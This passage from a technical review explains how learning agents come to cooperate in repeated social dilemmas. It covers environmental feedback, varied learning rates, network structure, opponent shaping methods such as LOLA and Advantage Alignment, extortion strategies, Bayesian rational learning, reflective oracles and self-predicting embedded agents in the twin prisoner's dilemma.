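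Economists study these learners because sellers that cooperate can keep prices high. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when several competitors used them.

### Patience and environmental feedback

An environment that deteriorates after defection can support cooperation even if the partner never retaliates. Geng and colleagues analysed a game in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit b. The benefit is larger in a productive state than in a degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Defecting therefore saves c now but lowers the next round's benefit. Unconditional cooperation is stable if

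γ > c / (b_productive − b_degraded)

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, γ must be above one third. In groups, each member has less influence on the environment, so cooperation is stable only below a certain group size. In one example, very patient agents can sustain cooperation in groups of up to four. Reputation can similarly support cooperation if agents are patient and usually know how their partner has treated others.

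Under these conditions, cooperation can last once agents have learned it, but defection can also be stable in the same game. In the simulations, agents that started by defecting were able to stop because each update used a limited sample of interactions, and chance variation sometimes made cooperating look better. In a stag hunt, agents stopped defecting quickly when the samples were small but kept defecting when they were large. The main simulations also used a γ of 0.999, so they show what extremely patient agents can learn.

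### Fast and slow learners

Differences in learning speed can lead a large population to cooperate when it would otherwise defect. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners that each played against everyone, with the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When all the learners had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they learned to cooperate almost all the time.

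At first, few players reciprocate strongly enough to reward cooperation, so p and q fall throughout the population. Fast learners soon defect unconditionally. An agent facing a defector loses by forgiving, but its willingness to return cooperation has almost no effect on its payoff because the defector hardly ever cooperates. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore stop forgiving but keep reciprocating, and end up close to tit-for-tat. Their reciprocity rewards others for cooperating, and the population moves to generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. There r is one half, so 2r − 1 is zero and no agent gains by changing.

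After random disturbances, populations with varied rates returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did. But variety doesn't help if the benefit of cooperation is too small, and results were mixed in populations of ten. Wolfe and Plotkin proved results for parts of this process, but the evidence for the whole process comes from simulation. Small random errors in learning also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, though an isolated pair with such errors still defected.

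### Who meets whom, and what they know

Real agents usually interact with only part of a population. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) placed 32 deep Q-learners, which use neural networks to estimate the value of each action, on 300 random networks. Each agent saw only its current partner's previous move. Mutual defection was more common in networks with more connections or shorter paths between agents. In one type of network, it never exceeded 60% of interactions when the average path was longer than three links, but often exceeded 80% when the average path was shorter than two and a half.

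Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of partner twice in a row, which has much the same effect as making it less patient. Short paths between agents also let defection spread faster. Geng and colleagues also found that agents learned to cooperate sooner in sparser networks, but they attribute this to the agents learning from smaller samples.

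When agents could choose their partners but could see only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30% if they could also see who the partner was. When identities are visible, a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it has chosen, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. When agents could see five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and revealing identities no longer made a statistically clear difference.

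## How do agents that influence each other's learning come to cooperate?

Agents that influence each other's learning can come to cooperate because each can make cooperation rewarding for the other. Unlike an ordinary learner, an agent that uses shaping considers how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. Shaping doesn't favour cooperation by itself, and an agent that shapes an ordinary learner often exploits it. Cooperation becomes more likely when the agents can shape each other.

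### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced shaping to multi-agent reinforcement learning with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

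V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the ordinary learning step that it expects from its partner. It therefore changes θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

where η is the partner's step size. The first term is the same as for an ordinary learner. The second multiplies what the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy by the agent's effect on the direction of that change. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the second term is zero, because nothing the agent does alters the partner's gain from defecting.

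In the repeated game, the second term can reverse the direction of learning. Take the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y, and the agent returns cooperation with probability r but always defects after a defection. Their long-run payoffs are then

V₁ = 1 + (2 − r)y

V₂ = 1 + (2r − 1)y

An ordinary learner lowers r because it saves a point each time it withholds cooperation. A LOLA agent raises r when −y + 2η(2 − r) is positive and lowers it when the expression is negative. If y is 0.2, r is 0.4 and η is 0.1, the expression equals −0.2 + 0.32 = 0.12, so the agent raises r. Once r passes one half, the partner gains by cooperating more. But if the partner already cooperates every time, the expression is negative, and the LOLA agent starts to return less cooperation.

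Foerster and colleagues used the same dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. On the original scale, two ordinary learners averaged 1.02 points per round and two LOLA agents averaged 1.94. LOLA agents behaved like tit-for-tat players in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. In a separate test, the researchers paired the methods with each other. The table shows the agent's payoff.

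| Agent's method | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learning** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

The agent earns more with LOLA whatever the partner does. But these agents had an unrealistic advantage because they could read their partner's exact policy. In a more complex game, two agents collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that could see each other's policies took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the policies from behaviour.

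### A partner that shapes back

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. This can push agents away from outcomes where ordinary learning would have settled. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the problem to agents that keep pressing forward because they expect their partner to give way.

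One remedy resembles the level-k hierarchy. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner is first-order, a third-order agent assumes a second-order partner, and so on. Willi and colleagues measured how inconsistent the agents' assumptions about each other's learning steps were with each other, and found that higher orders can reduce or increase this error. In one simple game with a small step size, it fell from 0.08 at the first order to 0.000002 at the sixth. With a step size ten times larger, it rose from 128 to 131,072.

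Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find a pair of learning rules that correctly account for each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using these rules earned nearly the highest possible total payoff, though not by playing tit-for-tat. But they also proved that even consistent rules can move agents away from the stable outcomes that LOLA fails to preserve, so mistaken assumptions about the partner can't fully explain that failure.

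### Shaping without a model of learning

An agent can instead learn by trial and error how its partner reacts over many learning steps. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes this as a larger game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode of the original game, and the reward is what that policy earns. The agent needs no formula for how its partner learns, and it can plan more than one learning step ahead. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) extended the approach to more complex games by using evolution strategies, which try random variations of a policy and favour those that do better.

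Whether agents learn to cooperate still depends on their training partner. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), agents trained this way against ordinary learners commonly exploit them, while two agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) made shaping simpler by building it into the value that an agent gives to each action. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in the same situation. With two agents, the method replaces agent i's advantage at time t with

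A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k), summed over k < t ] · Aⱼ(t)

The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for agent i, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and an action lowers agent i's payoff by 1 but raises j's by 2. If the sum is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so i becomes more likely to take the action. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, so i becomes less likely to take it. The agent learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to withhold help when they haven't. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy closely resembles tit-for-tat.

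*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. The agents ended with more total wealth than standard learners, including some standard learners that were rewarded for sustainable investing. However, the standard version of the simulation did not behave like a social dilemma, so Duque and colleagues first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method to train language models.

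Independent evidence for Advantage Alignment is weaker. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method's prisoner's dilemma result and failed in all six training runs. They had to rebuild the method because no code had been released for that experiment, so the failure may be due to their reconstruction.

### How extortion works

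Shaping can lead to exploitation because some strategies let a player reward a partner for cooperating while keeping most of the benefit. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0 after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move listed first. It returns 80% of its partner's cooperation and never forgives a defection. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the agent cooperates in 0.8y. Their long-run payoffs are

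agent: 1 + 2y − 0.8y = 1 + 1.2y

partner: 1 + 1.6y − y = 1 + 0.6y

An extortionate strategy makes an agent's gain over mutual defection χ times its partner's, whatever strategy the partner uses. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) classifies these strategies by the factor χ, which is greater than 1. In an example where χ is 2, the partner still earns most by always cooperating, which gives it 1.6 and the agent 2.2. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that unconditional cooperation is the best reply to extortion in general.

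| Share of cooperation returned | Agent's payoff if the partner always cooperates | Partner's payoff | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 | Partner gains nothing |

Extortion fails when both players use it and neither adapts. Each then cooperates only 80% as often as the other. In the long run this is possible only if both stop cooperating, which gives each a payoff of 1. This helps explain why extortioners do badly in evolutionary simulations. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that they succeed only in very small populations, and that selection favours replacing them with more generous strategies.

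People don't always give in to extortion either. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) discusses an earlier experiment in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity was more profitable. The paper suggests that the subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn.

### When two extortioners keep learning

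If both extortioners can adapt, each has a reason to cooperate more. Against a partner that returns 80% of cooperation, each additional act of cooperation is worth 0.6. An agent that starts forgiving 10% of defections therefore raises its own payoff from 1 to 1.14 and its partner's to 1.27. If both do this, each gets 1.33.

Ordinary gradient learning can then lead them to full cooperation. Let p and q again be an agent's chances of cooperating after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected. Suppose both agents start with p = 0.8 and q = 0 and learn at the same speed to increase their long-run payoffs. As they learn, (1 − p)² + q² stays at 0.04, so q is 0.2 when p reaches 1. They stop there, where both always cooperate and get 2 each.

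Learners with random strategies seldom meet a partner that reciprocates enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Agents that can shape how others learn have a selfish reason to become such partners. They reward cooperation to benefit from a learner, but this also makes cooperating worthwhile for any other agent that adapts.

In simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*) found that agents that could observe their partner's learning, called shapers, learned to extort ordinary learners, even if they started by always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Cooperation also emerged in groups that included both ordinary learners and shapers. Groups of only shapers kept defecting, because no agent could observe another learning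 within an episode and so discover that rewarding cooperation benefits the agent that does it.

The analysis also explains when LOLA works. When a LOLA agent looks a few steps ahead, the learner it models is much like its actual partner, another LOLA agent. When it looks many steps ahead, the modeled learner becomes too easy to influence, so both agents adopt extortion strategies and get low payoffs.

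Meulemans and colleagues also tested CleanUp-lite, in which two agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, and either agent can freeze the other. The shapers made ordinary learners do more of the cleaning, but shared the work more fairly with each other. Lee and colleagues, again working without released code, could not reproduce the cooperation reported for mixed groups in the repeated dilemma.

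### One network as both learner and shaper

These experiments assign some agents to be ordinary learners and others to be shapers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this division by giving each agent a neural network that can play both roles. Within a game, the network adapts its behaviour to earlier rounds without changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training. This makes it a fast learner that a partner can influence. Between games, training slowly changes the weights, which is how the network can learn to influence others.

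Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with each payoff 1 lower than those used here. An agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed policy that depended only on the last round, with five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. Although the game has a fixed ending, Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough to imitate an endless game for networks as small as theirs.

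They used two training methods. One was a standard reinforcement learning method called advantage actor-critic. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 further rounds and then adjusts its predicted choice of action:

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β Q(h, a))

Here h is the history of play, p is the network's prediction of its own action, and Q is the simulated reward. With β at 0.01, an action that leads to 10 more points than the alternative becomes only about a tenth more likely relative to it. The agent then trains on the games it has played this way, so small improvements accumulate over 30 rounds. Weis and colleagues connect the stable points of this process to embedded equilibria, in which agents also predict themselves.

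Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then used the predictive method to examine the process one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only with the random fixed policies. The best reply differs from one policy to another, so the agent learned to identify its partner during the game and adapt to it.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, since the frozen one responded by cooperating on unfair terms.
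3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then reinforced the change.
4. In the mixed pool, these pressures operate together. The fixed partners keep the agents adaptable, and their adaptability gives other learners something to shape.

### Why diversity and uncertainty matter

Removing either the fixed partners or the uncertainty about the partner's identity led to mutual defection. In one test, the agents trained only with another learning agent, so they had no variety of partners to make them develop a general ability to adapt. In the other, the pool of partners stayed the same, but at the start of a game the agents received either a fixed partner's action probabilities or a label identifying the partner as a learner. These agents didn't have to work out how their partner behaved, and they could learn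 to defect against learners while still responding well to the fixed policies.

The main results and both of these tests are based on ten training runs per condition, which is reasonable evidence for this particular game. The third step was less reliable with the standard method. In five runs, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

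It is also unclear how much the result depends on the mix of partners. Agents played half of their games against random policies, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but unlike any real population. Removing those partners entirely shows that they matter, but not how many are needed or how varied they must be. The experiments also involved only two players in a single matrix game, where an agent can easily see whether its partner has defected.

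The second step shows a risk for systems whose weights stay fixed after release. If an agent adapts within a game but no longer trains, anyone who trains against it can exploit it. With the payoffs used here, the exploiting agent earned about 1.9 points per round with the predictive method and about 2.25 with the standard one. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 points, so only the standard method did better than cooperating, but the exploiter earned more than its partner with both. To reach cooperation, the exploited agent has to train too.

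### A learning rule that discovers shaping

Lee and colleagues asked whether a computer could discover a shaping rule for itself. After each match of 20 rounds, their system, DUOS, uses the agent's moves and rewards and its partner's moves to adjust the agent's probability of cooperating in each of the five situations. During development, a search favoured rules that earned the agent more over a lifetime of matches. The basic training mixture was 40% copies of DUOS, 40% ordinary learners, 10% near-constant cooperators and 10% near-constant defectors.

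When DUOS played an ordinary learner, both initially cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. The possible payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points per round. Over the whole series, DUOS averaged 3.96 points and the learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 point it would have earned under mutual defection.

A fixed extortion strategy can't do this, because its partner always gains something by cooperating. DUOS keeps changing its policy, so the learner adapts to a policy that DUOS then abandons. When Lee and colleagues made DUOS use its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

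Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, reached 99.8% cooperation by the end, even when the copies came from separate training runs. The same system learned both to exploit and to cooperate, depending on how its partner responded. DUOS also had the highest average score in a nine-method tournament in this game. Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for each main game, although the one from the prisoner's dilemma worked fairly well in two other matrix games. In the coin game, however, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and didn't shape its partner.

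The tournament also shows that two exploiters can do badly against each other. In the game of Chicken, players get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Two earlier model-free shapers, trained only against ordinary learners, each earned about 3.9 points per round against them. When the two shapers played each other, they earned 0.06 and 0.26 because neither would swerve.

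### Reciprocity without seeing the partner's rewards

An agent can also influence a learner with a simple policy of reward and punishment. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, developed a way to do this when the agent sees only its own rewards. The agent predicts its partner's action b in response to its own action a, and values a as follows:

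Q_coop = Q(a, b) + α Q(b, a)

Q(a, b) is the agent's estimate of its own long-term reward, and swapping the actions to get Q(b, a) gives a rough estimate of its partner's. The dilemma in this experiment has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With α at 1 and later rounds ignored, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4 if the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore always cooperates, which makes it easy to exploit. Against a selfish learner using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, it earned 0.7 and the learner earned 3.7.

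To prevent this, the agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. It keeps a running total of how much less its partner's actions give it than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and returns to cooperation. With this rule, the agent and the PPO learner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points, while two PPO learners earned 2. The rule worked even when both agents were learning from scratch.

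Morri and colleagues built reciprocity into the agent by choosing its adjusted values and its rule for punishment, so only the PPO learner's cooperation is emergent. The learner still optimizes only its own reward, and it comes to cooperate because defecting no longer earns it more.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-lite, where agents must coordinate their work. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14, compared with 18 for a PPO learner paired with the always-cooperative agent and 16 for one paired with the punishing agent. These averages come from five runs with large variation, so the ranking is uncertain. The method also assumes that both agents have the same actions and a similar payoff structure, although the payoffs may differ. Morri and colleagues limited it to two players because an agent with only one partner always knows whom to punish.

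## Would agents that predict themselves and each other without limit cooperate?

Agents with unlimited reasoning would not necessarily cooperate. Under the right conditions, they learn to predict each other almost perfectly, so they avoid the mistakes caused by modeling their partner too shallowly. But two agents can correctly predict that both will defect. Cooperation becomes possible even in a single round if agents also predict themselves and treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Philosophers have long disputed whether it is rational to reason this way.

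### Rational learning

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players with no limits on calculation in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a probability for each strategy its partner might use. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them. Both players' beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, a demanding condition which means that each gives positive probability to the strategy its partner actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict the rest of the game accurately, and that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

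Even a tiny grain is enough, because the true strategy gains probability whenever the partner's move surprises the agent. Suppose the partner follows a deterministic strategy to which the agent at first gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each time the partner makes a move that the agent thought no more than 50% likely, the probability of the true strategy at least doubles. Since that probability can't exceed 1, the partner can make at most nine such moves, however long the game lasts.

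The players may stay wrong about moves that nobody makes. If both always cooperate, neither learns how the other would have responded to a defection. In a repeated game where players know their own payoffs and see every move, their play still nearly matches that of some Nash equilibrium despite these errors.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition is easy to meet. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only grim triggers, including ones that start defecting unprovoked after a set round. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another grim trigger. For example, an agent that expects its partner to defect in round 10 may want to defect in round 9.

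In a smaller version with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the outcome depends on the agents' starting beliefs. Suppose each agent thinks that with probability p its partner will cooperate until the agent defects, and that with probability 1 − p its partner will always defect. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating with the first kind of partner is worth 20 points and defecting is worth 12. With the second kind, trying to cooperate earns 1 point less than defecting. Cooperating is therefore better if 8p is more than 1 − p, which means p is above one ninth. Two agents that start with p at 20% cooperate forever, and two that start at 5% defect forever. Both pairs have a grain of truth, predict each other perfectly from the second round and play an equilibrium.

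### Why the condition is hard to meet

An agent that may meet many kinds of partner needs a much larger model space, which must also contain the best responses of partners who hold beliefs about the agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why one can't simply add the missing strategies. If agent 2 adds agent 1's strategy to its model space, its beliefs change, and so may its best response. Agent 1 must then add this new strategy, which may change agent 1's best response, and so on. Finite nesting avoids this loop by assuming that the partner reasons less deeply than the agent does, so two agents that reason equally deeply can't both be right about each other.

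Including every strategy that a computer could carry out doesn't solve the problem either. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers all computable environments and plans perfectly. But no computer can run AIXI, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI agent.

Another difficulty arises in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players used deterministic strategies and could predict each other, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. In equilibrium both choose at random, but a player who maximises expected payoff always has a deterministic best response, and so has no positive reason to randomise.

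Nachbar proved in 1997 that the difficulty extends to many repeated games. Roughly, if players can learn to predict a rich set of strategies that doesn't favour particular actions, their best responses tend to lie outside that set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that in some very simple games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs will almost certainly fail to learn each other's behaviour, even roughly, and stay far from equilibrium. These results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but they suggested that its main condition might rarely hold. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial set of strategies that meets this condition.

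### Reflective oracles

The solution gives all agents access to a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions such as whether a program is more than 50% likely to output A, even when that program consults the same oracle. An agent can ask the oracle about a partner instead of simulating the partner, so the two don't simulate each other forever.

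Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting A is above 50%, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer randomly when the true probability equals the one in the question. It says yes half the time, so the program outputs A with a probability of exactly 50%.

This also explains how a best-responding agent can come to randomise in matching pennies. To choose between actions a and b, the agent asks the oracle whether an event with this probability is more than 50% likely:

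½ [V(a) − V(b) + 1]

V is the expected value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1. If action a is better than the other, the probability is above one half, and the agent plays a. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle can answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random too.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to construct a class that includes the Bayesian agents that reason about it. They proved that agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown environment, if they explore enough. Agents can do this through Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Without exploration, an agent may never try an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous. Wyeth and colleagues later proved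 convergence for Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which players know the game and need no artificial exploration.

These results are purely theoretical. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, but it can't compute how close the approximation is. The agents must also share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a kind of precomputed consistency, which is a strong assumption to make about strangers who haven't agreed on anything beforehand.

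The solution also doesn't make agents cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may not converge to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their starting beliefs and on chance. This is true even when the agents' interests agree. In the matching game, two perfect predictors that expect each other to play B will both play B. Unlimited reasoning can correct false predictions, but it doesn't help agents leave a bad equilibrium that they predict correctly.

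### Agents that also predict themselves

In the models so far, an agent has beliefs about its partner and the world, but not about itself. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their embedded agents consider whole "universes", each of which describes both how the agent will act and how everything else will respond. An embedded agent is therefore also uncertain about its own policy, and it learns from its own actions. After a history h and an action a, it changes the probability of universe λ to

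w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe, and ρ(a | h) is the average of that probability over all universes. If the agent and its partner tend to cooperate in the same universes, cooperating makes the agent more confident that its partner is cooperating too. They move at the same time, so the agent's move can't have caused its partner's.

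Such links can exist because agents have a common origin, like two copies of one AI model, or because they have found the same solution to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity and measure it by

S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν)) ]

where π is the agent's policy and ν is its environment, including the partner. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two policies, both for itself and for its partner. If these beliefs are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼, and S is 0. If the agent is sure that both have the same policy, each matching pair has a probability of ½. With logarithms to base 2, S is then log(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. If S is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one, and Kalai and Lehrer's results apply again.

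### The twin dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself, and knows it. More generally, let r be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected payoffs given each choice are

cooperate: 2r + 0(1 − r) = 2r

defect: 1r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if r, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, is above ¾. With an exact copy, r is 1, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If r is 0.9, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. If r is 0.5, the choices are unrelated, and it expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

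At the threshold, the partner cooperates 75% of the time when the agent does and 25% of the time when it doesn't. This difference of one half is the same as the reciprocity that makes cooperation worthwhile in the repeated game. In the repeated game, though, the partner responds to what the agent has done, while here the agent's choice is only evidence of what the partner is doing.

Agents needn't know at the start that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues analyse two identical agents that play a repeated dilemma but care only about the current round, so the threat of punishment doesn't affect their choices. Each starts with a probability α that its partner is a copy, and otherwise treats the partner's policy as an independent random draw. Cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting if the partner is a copy, and 1 point less if it isn't. The agents should therefore cooperate once they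 are more than 50% sure that they are copies.

After k rounds of mutual defection, this belief is

α / (α + (1 − α) mₖ)

where mₖ is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect k times in a row against a defector. Suppose α is 25%, and mₖ falls from 100% to 60%, 40% and 30% over the first three rounds:

| Mutual defections so far | Belief that the partner is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
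| 0 | 25% | Defect |
| 1 | 36% | Defect |
| 2 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 53% | Cooperate |

Each mutual defection makes the agents more confident that they are alike. Once they are confident enough to cooperate, they do so forever. But if mₖ never falls below 20%, two agents that start with α at 10% will never be more than about 36% sure that they are alike, so they always defect. In that case, they can end up cooperating only if α starts above one sixth.

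### What the agents converge to

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a situation in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including the link between its actions and its partner's, and in which those beliefs correctly predict what happens. They prove that embedded agents come as close as one likes to such an equilibrium, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, under these assumptions:

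- The game repeats forever, and agents know their payoffs and see every move.
- Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including its own policy.
- Each agent gives every possible history and action some probability, so it always has a prediction about what would follow.
- Each agent plans optimally over the whole future.

An embedded equilibrium is stricter because the agents must know each other's policies and share one view of how those policies are related, which they use to predict what happens if one of them deviates. If all agents start with identical beliefs, their play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also an embedded equilibrium for some view of how the policies are related, so the theory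 allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

It also relies on beliefs that the agents never test. Twins that always cooperate believe that if one defected, the other would too, but neither ever defects. This becomes a serious weakness when agents don't know the reward function or can't see everything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent might believe that departing from its routine would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it would never depart from the routine and never discover its mistake.

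Much therefore depends on the starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues favour a version of Occam's razor that makes a universe less probable the longer its shortest description is. A universe with two copies of an agent has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity, which is an argument for a high α. They prove that beliefs of this kind always link an agent's policy to its environment, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs. But the theorem doesn't show that α passes the threshold in any particular game. A universe with two copies is more probable than any one universe with two different agents, but there are far more universes of the second kind, and together they may be more probable. The probabilities also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions.

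Meulemans and colleagues meet the grain-of-truth condition with either a reflective oracle or a new reflective universal inductor, which predicts agents that use its own predictions. The inductor requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and limits how often they can consult it for each action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Agents that gradually plan further ahead still converge to an approximate equilibrium, but those that always plan the same number of steps ahead may never learn to respond optimally, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

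No computer can run these ideal agents, and any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit would remain in an approximation. The self-predicting networks that Weis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate, but only when they trained with varied partners who weren't identified to them.

### Is a choice evidence or only a cause?

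Under causal decision theory, agents judge actions only by what they cause. In the twin dilemma, an agent's choice doesn't affect its partner's, and whatever the partner does, the agent gets 1 point more by defecting, as in the ordinary dilemma. A causal theorist can therefore accept that r is 1 and still defect. Suppose a gene caused both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself was harmless. Smoking would then be evidence that a person had the gene, but quitting wouldn't remove it. Similarly, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the twin to do so.

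Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Its defenders can reply that a twin can't get the extra point from defecting, because two copies with the same information make the same choice, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. Evidential twins get 2 points each, while causal twins get 1. The causal theorist can answer that agents disposed to cooperate do better in this situation, but that this doesn't make cooperating the rational choice once the partner's move is settled.

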